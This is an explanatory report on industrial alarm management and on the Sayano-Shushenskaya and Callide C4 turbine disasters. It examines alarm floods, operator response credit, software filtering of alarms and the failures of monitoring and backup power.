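HSE published a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries in 1998. A year later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body of industrial companies, issued a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, with HSE's input. Two formal standards followed, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the international IEC 62682. EEMUA describes both as aligned with its guide. The contents list of the guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has Milford Haven as the first example of the consequences of poor alarm performance.

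These two standards set a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady running. The target is based on a rule of thumb that each alarm takes ten minutes to deal with, which will not suit every plant. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. Engineers count a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The standards set a target of less than 1 percent of the time in flood. In the final minutes at Milford Haven, each operator's share was equivalent to about 128 alarms in ten minutes, nearly 13 times the threshold for a flood.

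The documents also recommend that about 80 percent of alarms have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. These percentages apply to alarms that sound, while the 87 percent at Milford Haven applies to all configured alarms, but the gap between the figures is too large for this difference to matter much.

The main method for reaching these targets is alarm rationalisation. A team that includes operators reviews the alarms and checks that each has a cause, a consequence if nobody acts, a defined response and enough time for that response. For example, the compressor's high-pressure alarm sounds at 22 bar. The likely cause is a controller fault, and if nobody acts, the compressor shuts down automatically at 24 bar. The defined response is to slow the motor by hand. If the pressure climbs by half a bar a minute, the operator has four minutes to respond, so the alarm passes if the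 response takes two. If it takes six, the team must find an earlier warning, automate the response or stop counting the alarm as a safeguard.

Lowering the setting to 21 bar would give the operator two more minutes, but the alarm would then sound more often in normal running. A pressure that hovers around the setting can also set off the alarm repeatedly. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, a gap between the value at which an alarm starts and the value at which it clears. With a deadband of half a bar, the 22-bar alarm would clear only once the pressure fell below 21.5 bar.

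Reviewing a whole plant this way takes a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore allows an existing plant to start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly, as long as its other figures are acceptable. The team can replay the past month's or year's alarms to see how many a proposed change would have removed.

One weakness of rationalisation is that its test of whether there is enough time to respond assumes the operator is free when the alarm sounds. All 2,040 alarms at Milford Haven could have passed that test individually, and a lightning strike could still have set off hundreds of them at once. A plant therefore also needs a way to handle alarms in groups, such as logic that silences a pump's low-flow alarm when an operator has deliberately stopped the pump. Silencing alarms can also be dangerous, and EEMUA's 2024 guide includes an example of a hazard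 study for it.

### How much credit an operator's response can earn

Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, three specialists in automation and safety, describe a safety alarm as an ordinary alarm with the added question of how much risk it can reduce. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats an alarm and its response as a "low integrity" function if the owner claims that it reduces the risk of a major accident by up to a factor of ten. An owner who claims more must treat the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system under the international standard IEC 61511. The standard allows a person to be part of such a system, but the owner must then design, test and document the whole chain as rigorously as an automatic shutdown.

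Operator error takes up nearly all of the allowance for failure. If the sensor and alarm fail once in a hundred demands, the valve twice in a hundred and the operator once in ten, the response fails in about 13 percent of demands, because any one failure defeats it. That is a risk reduction factor of roughly eight. To claim a factor of 20 with the same equipment, the owner would have to show that the operator fails no more than about once in fifty demands. Few plants could produce that evidence, because serious alarms are rare and each differs from the last.

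*Plug holes in swiss cheese model* (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2017) attributes few failures to operators who know the right action but perform the wrong one, such as turning the wrong valve. It attributes more to nuisance alarms, alarm floods, poor displays and inadequate training, all of which affect whether operators notice and understand the problem. Better valves or clearer labels may therefore not help much.

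During an alarm flood, a second alarm against the same accident adds much less protection than an owner calculates by multiplying the credit for each. If each alarm is credited with reducing the risk tenfold, multiplying the two gives a hundredfold reduction. But both alarms reach the same person in the same minute, among the same 275 messages, so someone who misses one will quite likely miss the other. After Milford Haven, HSE's investigators recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm.

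### Which forecasts should sound an alarm

ISA defines an alarm as requiring a timely response from the operator. Most output from predictive maintenance software does not qualify. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, by the consultancy exida, excludes messages that are meant for a maintenance technician, need no urgent action or are only for information. One kind of non-alarm message is an alert, which exida's *To be an alarm or not to be* describes as something the operator should know about, shown separately from the alarms. Its example is a diagnostic message that calls for a response from maintenance staff.

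Applied to the compressor, these definitions sort the software's output as follows.

| Output | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bearing has about thirty days left | Maintenance queue | An engineer must order a part; the operator has nothing to do yet |
| The bearing will probably fail within the hour | Alarm, if it passes rationalisation | The operator can start the spare machine |
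| The pressure sensor disagrees with related readings | Alert to the operator, with a repair job for technicians | The operator may be working from a false picture |
| The machine's health score has slipped by two points | Log | Nobody needs to act |

The first two rows may describe the same bearing a month apart. If nobody repairs it, the forecast has to move from the queue to the alarm list, and someone has to write a rule for when. A reasonable rule is to move it when the bearing's predicted life is shorter than the time a crew needs to reach and repair the machine, if the operator can still act. Without such a rule, the forecast stays in the queue until the bearing fails.

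Older control systems offer some precedent for sorting alarms. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a physics laboratory's refrigeration plant, which sends critical alarms to staff at any hour but holds notifications of less critical ones until business hours. That suits a thirty-day forecast that arrives on a Saturday night, but it would be dangerous if the forecast had shortened to one day. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, has operators pass an alarm to technicians when its frequency or timing suggests a problem with the equipment itself. This uses the operators' knowledge of the machine but adds to their work.

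IEC 62682 offers little help with messages that are not alarms because its scope excludes them (BSI, *BS EN 62682*, 2015). ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), a technical report for people who design or receive such messages, fills part of the gap.

Putting everything on one screen adds to the operator's load, though it avoids having to decide who needs what. Suppose software watches 500 machines and produces one message per machine per week, or about 71 messages a day. At the benchmark rate, an operator can handle 144 alarms a day, so the forecasts alone would take up about half of that capacity. Many of them would be false, since failures are rare.

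Something similar happened with an earlier generation of smart instruments, which could report their own faults. In Emerson's *Intelligent Field Device Diagnostic Alarm Management*, Jonas Berge recalls that plants had to send operators either all of these diagnostic messages or none. Sending them all caused alarm floods, so the plants soon switched the messages off and lost the early warning. Maintenance planners also struggled, because every message had the same priority. Berge works for the company that sells the remedy, but his account is plausible, and it shows how overloading operators with messages can lead to no forecasts reaching anyone.

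### Letting software choose the alarms

Software that decides which alarms an operator sees could, in principle, reduce a flood of alarms to a few useful messages. The clearest recent account of the trade-off between reducing alarms and missing genuine ones comes from computer security, where analysts also receive more alerts than they can read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a filter as a function that passes or suppresses each alert based on its features. Because a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary check, the designer tries to suppress as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of genuine ones lost below a fixed limit, typically 2 percent in working systems, rather than maximize accuracy.

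Hiding 2 percent of important alarms may be acceptable during an alarm flood at a refinery. Suppose that an operator who normally misses 10 percent of important alarms misses half of them when hundreds arrive together. A filter that restored the operator's normal rate would reduce total misses to about 12 percent, including the alarms it hid. In normal operation, the same filter would raise misses from 10 to about 12 percent. On these figures, it would be better to use the filter only during floods. But designers can estimate the 2 percent only from past alarms, and a flood like the one at Milford Haven may have no precedent in the data.

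A more serious objection is that security filters mostly remove harmless alerts, whereas many alarms in a plant flood are true, such as those for high pressure or a filling drum. A plant filter would therefore have to separate causes from consequences, keeping the alarm for the shut valve and hiding those that followed from it. At Milford Haven the overfilled drum was one of the consequences, so such a filter might well have hidden the most important alarm, the one for the drum.

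Some researchers are trying to help with the response instead. *OperAItor* (2026) describes agents built on large language models that operate a chemical process and respond to its alarms. The agents use alarms as information, not as instructions, and have to address the underlying condition instead of treating each alarm as a separate target. Acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the process, which matters wherever software can acknowledge alarms, because a supervisor might see a quiet alarm list and assume the plant is stable. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) looks for measurements of operators' behaviour that predict whether they will respond correctly to an alarm, so that software can offer a recommendation in time. The paper acknowledges that such data is hard to obtain from working plants.

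If a filter stands between a safety alarm and the operator, it becomes part of the chain that the owner credits with reducing risk. HSE's guidance includes all the necessary connecting equipment in that chain, and there seems to be no reason to exempt a filter. A filter that hides 2 percent of important alarms would limit the risk reduction from any of them to a factor of 50, even if the operators and all the other equipment were perfect.

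Whether an operator who suspects a problem can find a filtered alarm depends on what "filtering" means. IEC 62682, whose usage the OPC Foundation reproduces in its own standard for industrial data, defines it as selecting which alarm records to display, so a hidden alarm can still be on another screen. The Norwegian *Principles for alarm systems design* uses the word for removing an alarm from every part of the system the operator can reach. It also requires designers to present all important safety-related alarms as "key alarms", which stay visible and usable during an overload. A plant could exempt key alarms from any filter, but its owner would first have to choose a small number of them, which Texaco had not managed to do with its high-priority alarms.

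## The Sayano-Shushenskaya dam accident: a warning that stopped nothing

The operators at Milford Haven had too many alarms to read in the time available, but the staff at Sayano-Shushenskaya, a hydroelectric station on the Yenisei river in southern Siberia, had about four months to respond to one rising measurement. Recorded vibration in the station's second turbine rose from April 2009 until it was more than five times the permitted limit. On 17 August the turbine's cover broke loose, water flooded the hall and 75 people died.

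Russia's industrial safety regulator, Rostekhnadzor, published its report that October and withdrew it after a few months, according to IAHR (2020), an association of hydraulic engineers. Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity* says the report found that faults in design, operation and repair all contributed, and that six senior officials had shown "negligence, laxity, and a lack of engineering thinking". A longer article, Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster*, draws on the turbine's logs.

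### The range in which the turbine shook

The station had ten 640-megawatt (MW) turbines. In each one, water from the reservoir fell through a pipe, passed a ring of adjustable guide vanes, turned a wheel called the runner and left through a draft tube underneath. A vertical shaft joined the runner to a generator above, and a heavy steel cover over the runner kept the water out of the turbine hall.

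At some outputs the water leaves the runner in a strong vortex that swings around inside the draft tube and sends pulses of pressure through the machine. *A dynamical model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant* (Leonov, Kuznetsov and Solovyeva, 2015) describes four zones of output, which engineers determined with full-scale tests in the late 1980s. Zone I, at low output, is allowed but inefficient. In zone II the turbine shakes and the water strikes it hard. Zone III is the efficient range for normal operation, and zone IV is forbidden. With the reservoir at its level on the day of the accident, Rostekhnadzor put zone II at 265 to 570 MW and zone III at 570 to 640 MW, which made zone II more than four times as wide as zone III.

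Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* reports that staff had known about the bad range, zone II, since the station's construction and were supposed to avoid it. But operating there was officially only "not recommended". Nobody could ban it outright, because a turbine has to pass through zone II to get from low output to high.

Leonov and colleagues reproduced the oscillations in a mathematical model that combined the turbine, its speed governor and its generator. Simpler models did not reproduce them. This suggests that the oscillations depended partly on how the machine and its controls interacted, which an engineer who inspected only the turbine could miss.

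### One night of following demand

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so some stations adjust their output as demand changes. JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the regulator's findings, reports that Bratsk, another Siberian station, normally did 80 percent of this work for the region and Sayano-Shushenskaya did 20 percent. At 8:31 p.m. on 16 August, a fire at Bratsk cut its communications with the regional control centre, and the dispatcher gave Sayano-Shushenskaya the whole job.

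The station's staff switched its joint controller, which divides a requested total among the turbines, to follow the regional centre's commands directly. At 11:14 p.m. the dispatchers also had turbine 2 started. Power Magazine reports that they considered it the station's most reliable unit because crews had recently serviced it, but also that staff had taken it offline in early August because of excessive vibration. The dispatchers therefore did not take the result of the recent service into account.

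Water Power Magazine reports that the station's output ranged from 2,800 to 4,400 MW overnight, with turbine 2 as the lead unit. In *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* (2021), Fedorov and Petrenya, two members of the official commissions, count 210 crossings of the bad range under the joint controller. Turbine 2 made five of them that night and broke during a sixth.

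The controller could have met demand without leaving any turbine in zone II. To supply 4,100 MW, for example, seven turbines could each have run at about 586 MW, inside zone III, with the others idle or in zone I. But a turbine had to pass through zone II whenever a change in demand required one more or one fewer turbine at high output. A controller designed only to match total output will keep sending a worn turbine through zone II unless engineers set its limits to account for wear. At 8:13 a.m. the plant's controller set turbine 2's output inside zone II, and the operators did not object.

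### Eighty studs

Eighty steel studs, each 8 centimetres thick, held the cover down. A stud that can carry a steady load for decades can still fail from metal fatigue under a smaller, varying load, because each cycle lengthens a crack slightly. The turbine turned more than 200,000 times in a full day of running, so even a slow-growing crack had many cycles in which to spread.

Fedorov and Petrenya report that most of the broken studs had failed by fatigue, with fatigue cracks covering an average of about 65 percent of the broken surface. Six studs were whole, with their threads intact, so they probably had no nuts when the cover came off. Power Magazine concludes that nobody had fitted those nuts. Fedorov and Petrenya say the nuts may have unscrewed, since vibration at unusually high frequencies can loosen a tightened stud.

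If the other 74 studs had all lost 65 percent of their metal, together they were roughly as strong as 26 sound studs. This estimate is crude because investigators recovered only some of the studs and a cracked one is weaker than its remaining area suggests. A parliamentary commission under Vladimir Pekhtin, a former hydroelectric engineer, also blamed the fastenings and found that managers had ignored a cracked and badly fastened cover, according to The Moscow Times' *Lawmakers Seek 6 Firings in Dam Disaster*.

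When the studs gave way, the water pushed up the cover, runner, shaft and generator rotor, together weighing about 1,700 tonnes. A 212-metre head of water exerts a pressure of about 21 bar, which is enough to lift that weight by pushing on a disc a little over three metres wide. The runner was nearly seven metres wide.

Engineers still disagree about what broke the studs. The regulator named varying loads on the machine as the main cause, but Science First Hand objects that the regulator never established the source of those loads. *Причины аварии на Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС в августе 2009 г* (2020) points to movement of the dam. A third explanation, which its author calls speculative in Water Power Magazine, is that the guide vanes shut too fast after a sudden loss of electrical load. The water in the draft tube would then have pulled apart and struck the cover from below as it rushed back together.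 IAHR notes that this would also account for the destruction of other turbines, which the official report left unexplained.

If the third explanation is right, an emergency stop at high output could itself have broken the weakened studs, and the safe action was a gradual shutdown. Operators would have needed to start that earlier, and to know that an emergency stop might be the wrong choice.

### Seventy-seven minutes to close the gates

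Repair work had brought more than a hundred people into the turbine hall that morning, instead of the usual dozen or so. They had only seconds to escape once the turbine cover came off. Most of the dead had been working in the hall or in the rooms below it.

Staff could no longer close the dam's intake gates remotely to cut off the water, because the flood had caused short circuits and the station had lost its own electricity supply. Interfax's *Watchdog to sum up results of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP disaster inquiry Sept 17* quotes the regulator's head, Nikolai Kutin, as saying that the safety mechanisms had failed to activate and that turbine 2 had no back-up power. Only turbine 5's guide vanes closed automatically. Two other turbines kept running under water for more than a minute, according to Kutin's account in Claims Journal (2009).

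The chief engineer ordered the gates closed by hand. Five men did it by flashlight, and they had to smash the metal doors of the room with the manual controls because nobody had the keys. They finished at 9:30 a.m., 77 minutes after the rupture. This stopped the flood, but too late to save most of the people below.

Applying the NRC's criteria for manual actions would have exposed this problem, because a single timed rehearsal would have revealed the locked door. *Siberian power plant blast causes revealed* (2009), a press report, says that the regulator's commission found the staff untrained for such an event. But even a well-drilled crew could hardly have closed the gates before the water reached the lower rooms, so the useful time to intervene was before the rupture.

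### A limit with no action attached

The turbine's bearing was permitted to vibrate by up to 160 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), measured from one extreme of its movement to the other. The vibration logged at the moment of failure was 840 microns. According to Power Magazine, it had grown fourfold since 21 April, which implies that it was about 210 microns then, already above the limit. It had been above 600 microns for a long period. The other turbines' readings were no higher than 200 microns.

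In 2009, a high vibration reading apparently could not stop the turbine automatically. Fedorov and Petrenya write that the rebuilt station was the first hydroelectric plant in the world to include vibration monitoring in its protection system. Other plants may have done this earlier, but the claim implies that Sayano-Shushenskaya had not done so before the accident.

The operators also had no clear rule for stopping the turbine themselves. The joint controller kept the turbine's output within ranges that were discouraged but permitted. The operators could presumably have objected to a load setting, though it is unclear whether they could have insisted. Their best reason for objecting was a reading from turbine 2's monitoring system. The plant's owner, RusHydro, had installed that system that year but had not formally accepted it for continuous use, so the operators were not allowed to rely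 on its data.

A Russian court placed the duty to act above the shift operators. The Investigative Committee of Russia's *In Khakassia sentence passed in Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP accident* lists seven people convicted of breaking safety rules: the station's director, its chief engineer, two of his deputies and three employees of the equipment monitoring service. The statement describes none of them as an operator on shift. One deputy had signed the certificate for the repair of January to March 2009, which was partly meant to fix the turbine's vibration, and rated the vibration "satisfactory". According to the Investigative Committee, two of the monitoring staff deliberately overrated the turbine's condition, and their head ignored a more than threefold rise in vibration. This account comes from the body that prosecuted them, but it is consistent with the logs, which show that vibration remained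 after the repair.

The people who could have stopped turbine 2 changed over the five months, and so did the cost.

| Period in 2009 | Who could have stopped turbine 2 | Reason available | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, end of the repair | The deputy who signed the certificate | The repair had not cured the vibration | A later return to service |
| April to July | The chief engineer or director, on the monitoring service's advice | Vibration over the limit and rising | Less spare capacity |
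| Early August to 16 August | The same people, by keeping it off | The turbine was already idle because of vibration | Almost none |
| Night of 16 to 17 August | Dispatchers, or operators if they could insist | Repeated crossings of zone II | Less room to follow demand |

The best time to intervene was early August, when the turbine was in reserve and could have been inspected without losing any electricity. Fatigue cracks were plainly visible where the cover was fastened, according to Power Magazine, and anyone who checked the nuts might have found six missing. The P-F interval was evidently long enough for a repair, but nobody required one before the turbine returned to service.

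### What the grid would have lost

With turbine 6 down for maintenance, stopping turbine 2 would have left the station with eight turbines and a combined rating of 5,120 MW. Its grid connection could carry only 4,400 MW, so on paper the shutdown would not have reduced the maximum power the station could deliver. But it would have left less capacity in reserve, and the other turbines would have had to cross zone II more often.

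An unplanned stop in the middle of that night would have been harder on the grid. Turbine 2 was producing 600 MW, about a seventh of the station's 4,100 MW output, all of which the grid lost at once in the accident. Bratsk was not available to make up a sudden loss, so a dispatcher had good reason to want every available turbine. This is an argument for deciding weeks earlier which turbines a dispatcher may use.

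The owner's priorities also favoured keeping the station running. In early July RusHydro announced that the station had set a record for electricity produced in 24 hours. The best-known official on Rostekhnadzor's list was Anatoly Chubais, former head of the national electricity company, who had approved the station for full operation in 2000. He accepted responsibility but said that shutting down equipment while waiting for maintenance money would have been a catastrophe for Siberia's economy. He may have been right about shutting down many machines for years, but the decision in August 2009 was whether to stop one turbine for perhaps a week.

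Stopping turbine 2 for a week's inspection would have lost at most about 0.11 terawatt-hours. The station generated about 23.5 terawatt-hours a year. If ignoring a true warning loses one year of the station's output, the inspection is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than about a 1 in 220 chance of being true. The real loss was greater, since crews did not finish replacing the turbines until December 2014, and this comparison leaves out the deaths.

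### If the sensor was wrong

The reading of 840 microns came from a monitoring system that nobody had formally accepted, so the sensor could have been faulty and its trend meaningless. Power Magazine and the Investigative Committee of Russia both treat the reading as real. The withdrawal of the turbine in early August and the cracked studs also suggest that it was. Fedorov and Petrenya expect the cracks to have grown to some extent as the vibration increased. But the studs could also have cracked over years of crossings, without a fourfold rise in vibration since April, so their condition does not prove that the sensor was accurate.

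If the readings were accurate, the station had months of warning. Whether vibration was 200 or 600 microns, staff kept monitoring the turbine or rated it acceptable. A better sensor or a more accurate forecast would have changed little, because there was no vibration level at which somebody had to stop the turbine.

If the vibration readings were false, the staff had spent weeks seeing dangerous levels reported for a turbine that kept running. Each uneventful day gave them another reason to disregard the readings, and a real increase would have looked the same as a false one. They would have had no usable warning on 17 August even if the turbine had begun to shake itself apart that night.

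A single rule would have covered both possibilities. When a reading is above the limit, the turbine stays off until someone finds the fault in the machine or shows that the sensor is wrong. A second sensor would settle many such cases. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the turbine, whereas at Sayano-Shushenskaya anyone who wanted to stop it had to make the case with data that the owner had not accepted.

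The main drawback of an automatic trip is false stops. With a limit of 160 microns, any other turbine that came near 200 would have had to stop too, and the trip might stop a healthy turbine every time it passed through zone II. Managers would soon raise the limit or switch the trip off. Engineers can reduce false stops by delaying the trip briefly while a turbine crosses the zone, or by setting one limit for an inspection and a higher one for an immediate stop.

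The rebuilt station's equipment addresses some of these problems. The new turbines vibrate several times less than the old ones and have a narrower bad range. The vibration protection has three duplicate channels, presumably so that one bad sensor neither stops a healthy turbine nor hides a failing one. It can also measure slow movements of about one cycle per second, which are hard to record reliably. Some plants also measure the strain in the studs, but those sensors can be faulty too. *Обоснование метода автоматического обнаружения и диагностики неисправностей датчиков* (Yukhra Rivas, 2026), a doctoral-level dissertation from St Petersburg, is about automatically detecting faulty sensors in such a system.

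## The Callide turbine failure: 34 minutes without displays

Callide C is a coal-fired power station in Queensland with two generating units. On the afternoon of 25 May 2021, the screens for one of them, Unit C4, went black while its turbine was running, leaving the operators with no readings. The turbine kept spinning at full speed for about half an hour with no oil reaching its bearings, and then it broke apart. Unlike the false indication at Three Mile Island, the blank screens did not reassure the operators, but the operators still could not work out what to do.

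CS Energy's *Callide Unit C4 recovery* says that everyone left the site and nobody was hurt. InDaily Queensland's *Safety ‘not valued’ by power plant operator before catastrophic explosion* (2024) says that elsewhere in the state, nine large generating units shut down and almost half a million households lost power. CS Energy, a state-owned company, runs the station and owns Callide C jointly with IG Power.

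CS Energy published its own technical findings in February 2024. It also commissioned an independent investigation led by forensic engineer Sean Brady and released the final report that July. The draft executive summary of Brady Heywood's *Technical and Organisational Investigation of the Callide Unit C4 Incident* details the sequence of events. The two investigations agree on the main technical points and differ mostly over how much anyone should have foreseen.

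### Two electrical supplies that needed each other

Unit C4 had two electrical systems. Alternating current (AC) ran most of the equipment, including the cooling, many of the valves and the pumps that forced oil into the bearings. Direct current (DC) ran the protection, control and monitoring systems, along with the emergency oil pumps. A battery charger powered by the AC system normally supplied the DC, with a battery as backup.

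To replace the charger, CS Energy had taken both the old charger and the battery out of service. Meanwhile, the unit drew its DC from Station DC, a supply with its own charger and battery. On 25 May, a crew was following a written list of steps to bring the new charger into service while the unit was generating.

The crew first connected the new charger, then disconnected Station DC. They were to connect the unit's own battery later. The station's designers had fitted a mechanical interlock to prevent two batteries from being connected to one DC system, so the crew had to disconnect the station's battery before connecting the unit's. Between those two steps, the new charger was the only source of DC for a running turbine.

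It did not respond quickly enough, and the DC voltage fell from about 243 volts to about 120. One of the protection systems, arc flap protection, reacted to the low voltage as if there were an electrical fault on the AC side, though there was none, and cut off the AC supply. The charger needed AC to run, so it shut down too, and the DC voltage fell to zero. All this took less than two seconds.

The steam valves closed when the AC failed, which was the safe response. In a normal shutdown, the protection system would then have disconnected the generator from the grid, but it had lost its electrical supply. A generator that stays connected after its steam stops draws electricity from the grid and turns as a motor, which engineers call motoring. The grid kept the rotor turning at about 3,000 revolutions per minute for 34 minutes, or roughly 100,000 turns.

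With no pump running, the film of oil between shaft and bearings disappeared and metal ground on metal. The bearings melted and the shaft softened, bent and began to wobble. The seals holding in the generator's hydrogen coolant also depended on pumped oil, so the hydrogen escaped and probably ignited. At 2:06 p.m. the turbine's blades probably caught on the casing, and the shaft broke in nine places. A piece weighing more than two tonnes flew five metres across the floor, and a 300-kilogram piece of equipment went 20 metres up and through the roof.

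The damaged generator was still connected. About 40 seconds later, when it was drawing nearly three times the power it was built to export, the protection at the Calvale substation detected a fault and disconnected the whole substation.

### Backups on the same supply

Unit C4 had several backups for a loss of power, and nearly all of them needed the supply that had failed.

| Equipment | What it needed | What happened |
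|---|---|---|
| Unit's protection systems | DC | Could not disconnect the generator |
| Emergency oil pumps | DC | No oil reached the bearings |
| New battery charger | AC | Shut down when the AC tripped |
| Emergency diesel generator | DC, to reset the switches between it and the unit | Ran, but could not supply the unit |
| Automatic changeover switch | Working control circuits | Damaged since January; manual operation only |
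| Substation protection | A supply outside the unit | Worked, after the turbine had broken up |

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that a designer had counted separately. A common way to estimate its effect is to assume that some fraction of each device's failures, written β, strikes its twin at the same time. If each device fails with probability *p*, the chance of losing both is about

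(1 − β)²*p*² + β*p*

Suppose that each of two oil pumps fails once in a hundred demands. If their failures are independent, the plant loses both pumps once in 10,000 demands. If a tenth of the failures are shared, it loses both about once in 925 demands, almost always because of a shared failure. Making each pump more reliable therefore helps much less than removing what they share. During the switching at Callide, the main and emergency pumps shared the new charger, although they had separate supplies on a drawing.

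When the power was lost, the steam valves closed, but the generator's circuit breaker stayed as it was. Each design choice is defensible, since a breaker that opened at every brief interruption to its supply would often shut down a healthy plant. Together, they left the turbine without steam and unable to disconnect from the grid.

### What the operators could know

At 1:33 p.m. the Callide operators lost both view and control of Unit C4, meaning they could no longer see what the unit was doing or make it do anything. Control engineers distinguish between these two losses. An operator who has lost only the view may still be able to press a stop button, and one who has lost only control can still tell someone else what to stop.

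| Time | State of the unit | What the unit's screens showed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1:33 p.m. | Generating; new charger being connected | Normal readings |
| 1:33 p.m. | DC and AC lost within two seconds | Nothing |
| 1:33 to 2:06 p.m. | Motoring without oil; hydrogen escaping | Nothing |
| 2:06 p.m. | Shaft breaks | Nothing |
| 2:07 p.m. | Substation disconnects | Nothing |

The operators therefore had no more information from their screens at 2:05 than at 1:34. They presumably knew that a crew had been switching the DC supply, and could have guessed that this had caused the blackout. They could not see whether the steam valves had closed, whether the generator was still connected, or whether the bearings had oil. Brady Heywood concludes that they could not take informed action.

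Disconnecting the generator was correct because the steam had stopped. If the steam valves had still been open, disconnecting it would have removed the load that held back the rotor, and with the protection not working, the turbine could have sped up until it burst. With blank screens, the operators could not tell whether the steam had stopped, so they could not make an informed decision, and it was reasonable to hesitate.

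### Three ways to stop it

The nearest remedy was the changeover switch, which was designed to move the unit's DC over to Station DC. The crew had disconnected Station DC moments earlier, and it was presumably still healthy. The switch could not do this automatically because it had been damaged in January 2021, in an incident that shut down two of the station's units. ESD News' *Callide C4 incident “could not have been anticipated”*, which reproduces much of the company's account, says the switch was available for manual operation on the day but nobody operated it.

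The company gives two reasons. The operators responsible for the unit could not tell what was wrong because the control room had no working systems. The crew who had been doing the switching were closest to where the fault could be fixed, but they left the switch room when the site was evacuated.

Evacuating was the right decision. People had died in the earlier accident at Sayano-Shushenskaya, and at Callide two tonnes of shaft were later thrown through the air. The crew also had little reason to think their switch room was safe, because the protection that cut the AC supply is meant to operate when the switchgear has an internal electrical arc that can kill anyone close by.

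A plant's owner may rely on someone to operate a switch by hand, but have an emergency plan that sends that person away. Applying the NRC's criteria for manual actions would have revealed this conflict, because they require that the operator can reach the equipment and work there safely. An emergency switch has to be somewhere people can stay, or be operable from a distance.

Staff at the Calvale substation, or the grid company's controllers, could presumably have disconnected the unit from outside. The substation had power and its protection was working. Disconnecting C4 alone would have cost the grid nothing, because from 1:33 onwards the unit was consuming electricity. (Disconnecting the whole substation, as the protection eventually did, was far more disruptive, and began the destabilisation of the Queensland grid.)

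Someone first had to know this was necessary. The substation had independent power, but its protection reacted only when the damaged generator began to draw an enormous current. A motoring generator draws far less, so for 33 minutes the flow probably did not look like a fault at the substation.

The remaining option was a telephone call between the control room and the grid company. The operators knew that they had lost a running unit's displays during work on its DC supply, while the grid's instruments could presumably show which way the electricity was flowing. A negative reading for C4's output would have shown that the unit was drawing power, which meant that its steam had stopped and the operators needed to disconnect the generator from the grid. But if the operators had reported only that C4 had stopped generating, it would have sounded like an ordinary trip, and neither side would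 have had much reason to look further.

### Whether more time would have helped

If the black screens count as the warning, the operators had up to 33 minutes to prevent the shaft from breaking. If calling the grid company, checking the direction of flow and opening a breaker takes ten minutes, the time margin is 230 percent, above the 100 percent that the NRC's experts recommended.

The calculation assumes that somebody knows whom to call and what to ask. Otherwise, the time required has no obvious upper limit, because operators learn nothing new by watching a blank screen. The time available also depends on what the operators were trying to save. A heavy rotor at 3,000 revolutions per minute can ruin its bearings soon after the oil stops, so it was probably too late to save them after the first few minutes. Brady Heywood judges that if the changeover switch had partly restored the DC supply,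 the unit would still have suffered significant damage but would probably not have broken up.

A second half-hour would therefore have helped mainly someone with a reading from outside the unit, who would already have had enough time. A rule written in advance would have helped more. Under one such rule, operators who lost every screen for a running unit would call the substation and ask which way the power was flowing. If it was flowing into the unit, they would have the substation disconnect the unit at once. If it was flowing out, they would stop the steam first. Operators could follow this rule without a diagnosis and from outside the site. To write it, though, someone must have imagined losing every display, the situation for which plants are least likely to have a procedure.

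### A plan that followed the rules

Brady Heywood found that the design and execution of the switching, and the decisions around it, followed CS Energy's processes, and that those processes were deficient. They required planners to consider the danger to the people doing the work, but not what a failed step might do to the turbine.

Personal safety means protecting individual workers from electric shocks, falls and burns, while process safety means preventing the plant itself from exploding, catching fire or flying apart. A company can be careful about personal safety and neglect process safety, and its injury record may look good until the accident. According to InDaily Queensland, the final report found that CS Energy did not value safety.

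The charger replacement should also have gone through management of change, in which engineers review an alteration for new hazards before it enters service. Milford Haven's owner had skipped a similar review when it changed the pumps on the flare drum. At Callide, there was some evidence that staff followed this procedure early in the project, but none that they did so later. Even where they followed it, they did not identify the risks.

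One result was that the charger met its specification but could not do what the switching required. A battery supplies any sudden demand instantly, which gives the charger time to catch up. The specification was written for the two working together and included no requirement for how fast the charger must respond alone. Because the tests checked the charger against this specification, more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

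The company had also known since an event in 2010 that the system could not take two batteries at once. It proposed work to understand this limitation but did not complete it. Brady Heywood says that neither a risk assessment nor proper management of change would necessarily have prevented the accident. That seems fair for the arc flap protection, whose reaction to a low DC voltage was hard to predict, but too generous for the switching. Anyone who asked what else would power the DC system if the new charger failed at that step would have seen from the list of steps that nothing would.

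### CS Energy's response

In February 2024 the company attributed the accident to the simultaneous failure of key equipment and backups, in events that "could not have been anticipated". "Simultaneous" is misleading, because only the charger failed that afternoon. The changeover switch had been out of automatic service for about four months, the written plan left the battery disconnected, and the protection that cut the AC supply was reacting to the charger. Nobody could have been expected to predict the whole chain, but people needed only to notice that a running turbine was about to depend on one untried device.

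The company has a better defence on the switch. It had investigated the January damage and designed a modification, which was not yet ready but was on schedule. After the final report, the chief executive, Darren Busine, said that on the company's reading a lack of maintenance did not cause the accident, according to ESD News' *Forensic report blames CS Energy for Callide C explosion*. This may be right, but a plant can be unfit for a particular job while a repair is on schedule, and the people who planned the switching apparently did not consider that the switch was broken.

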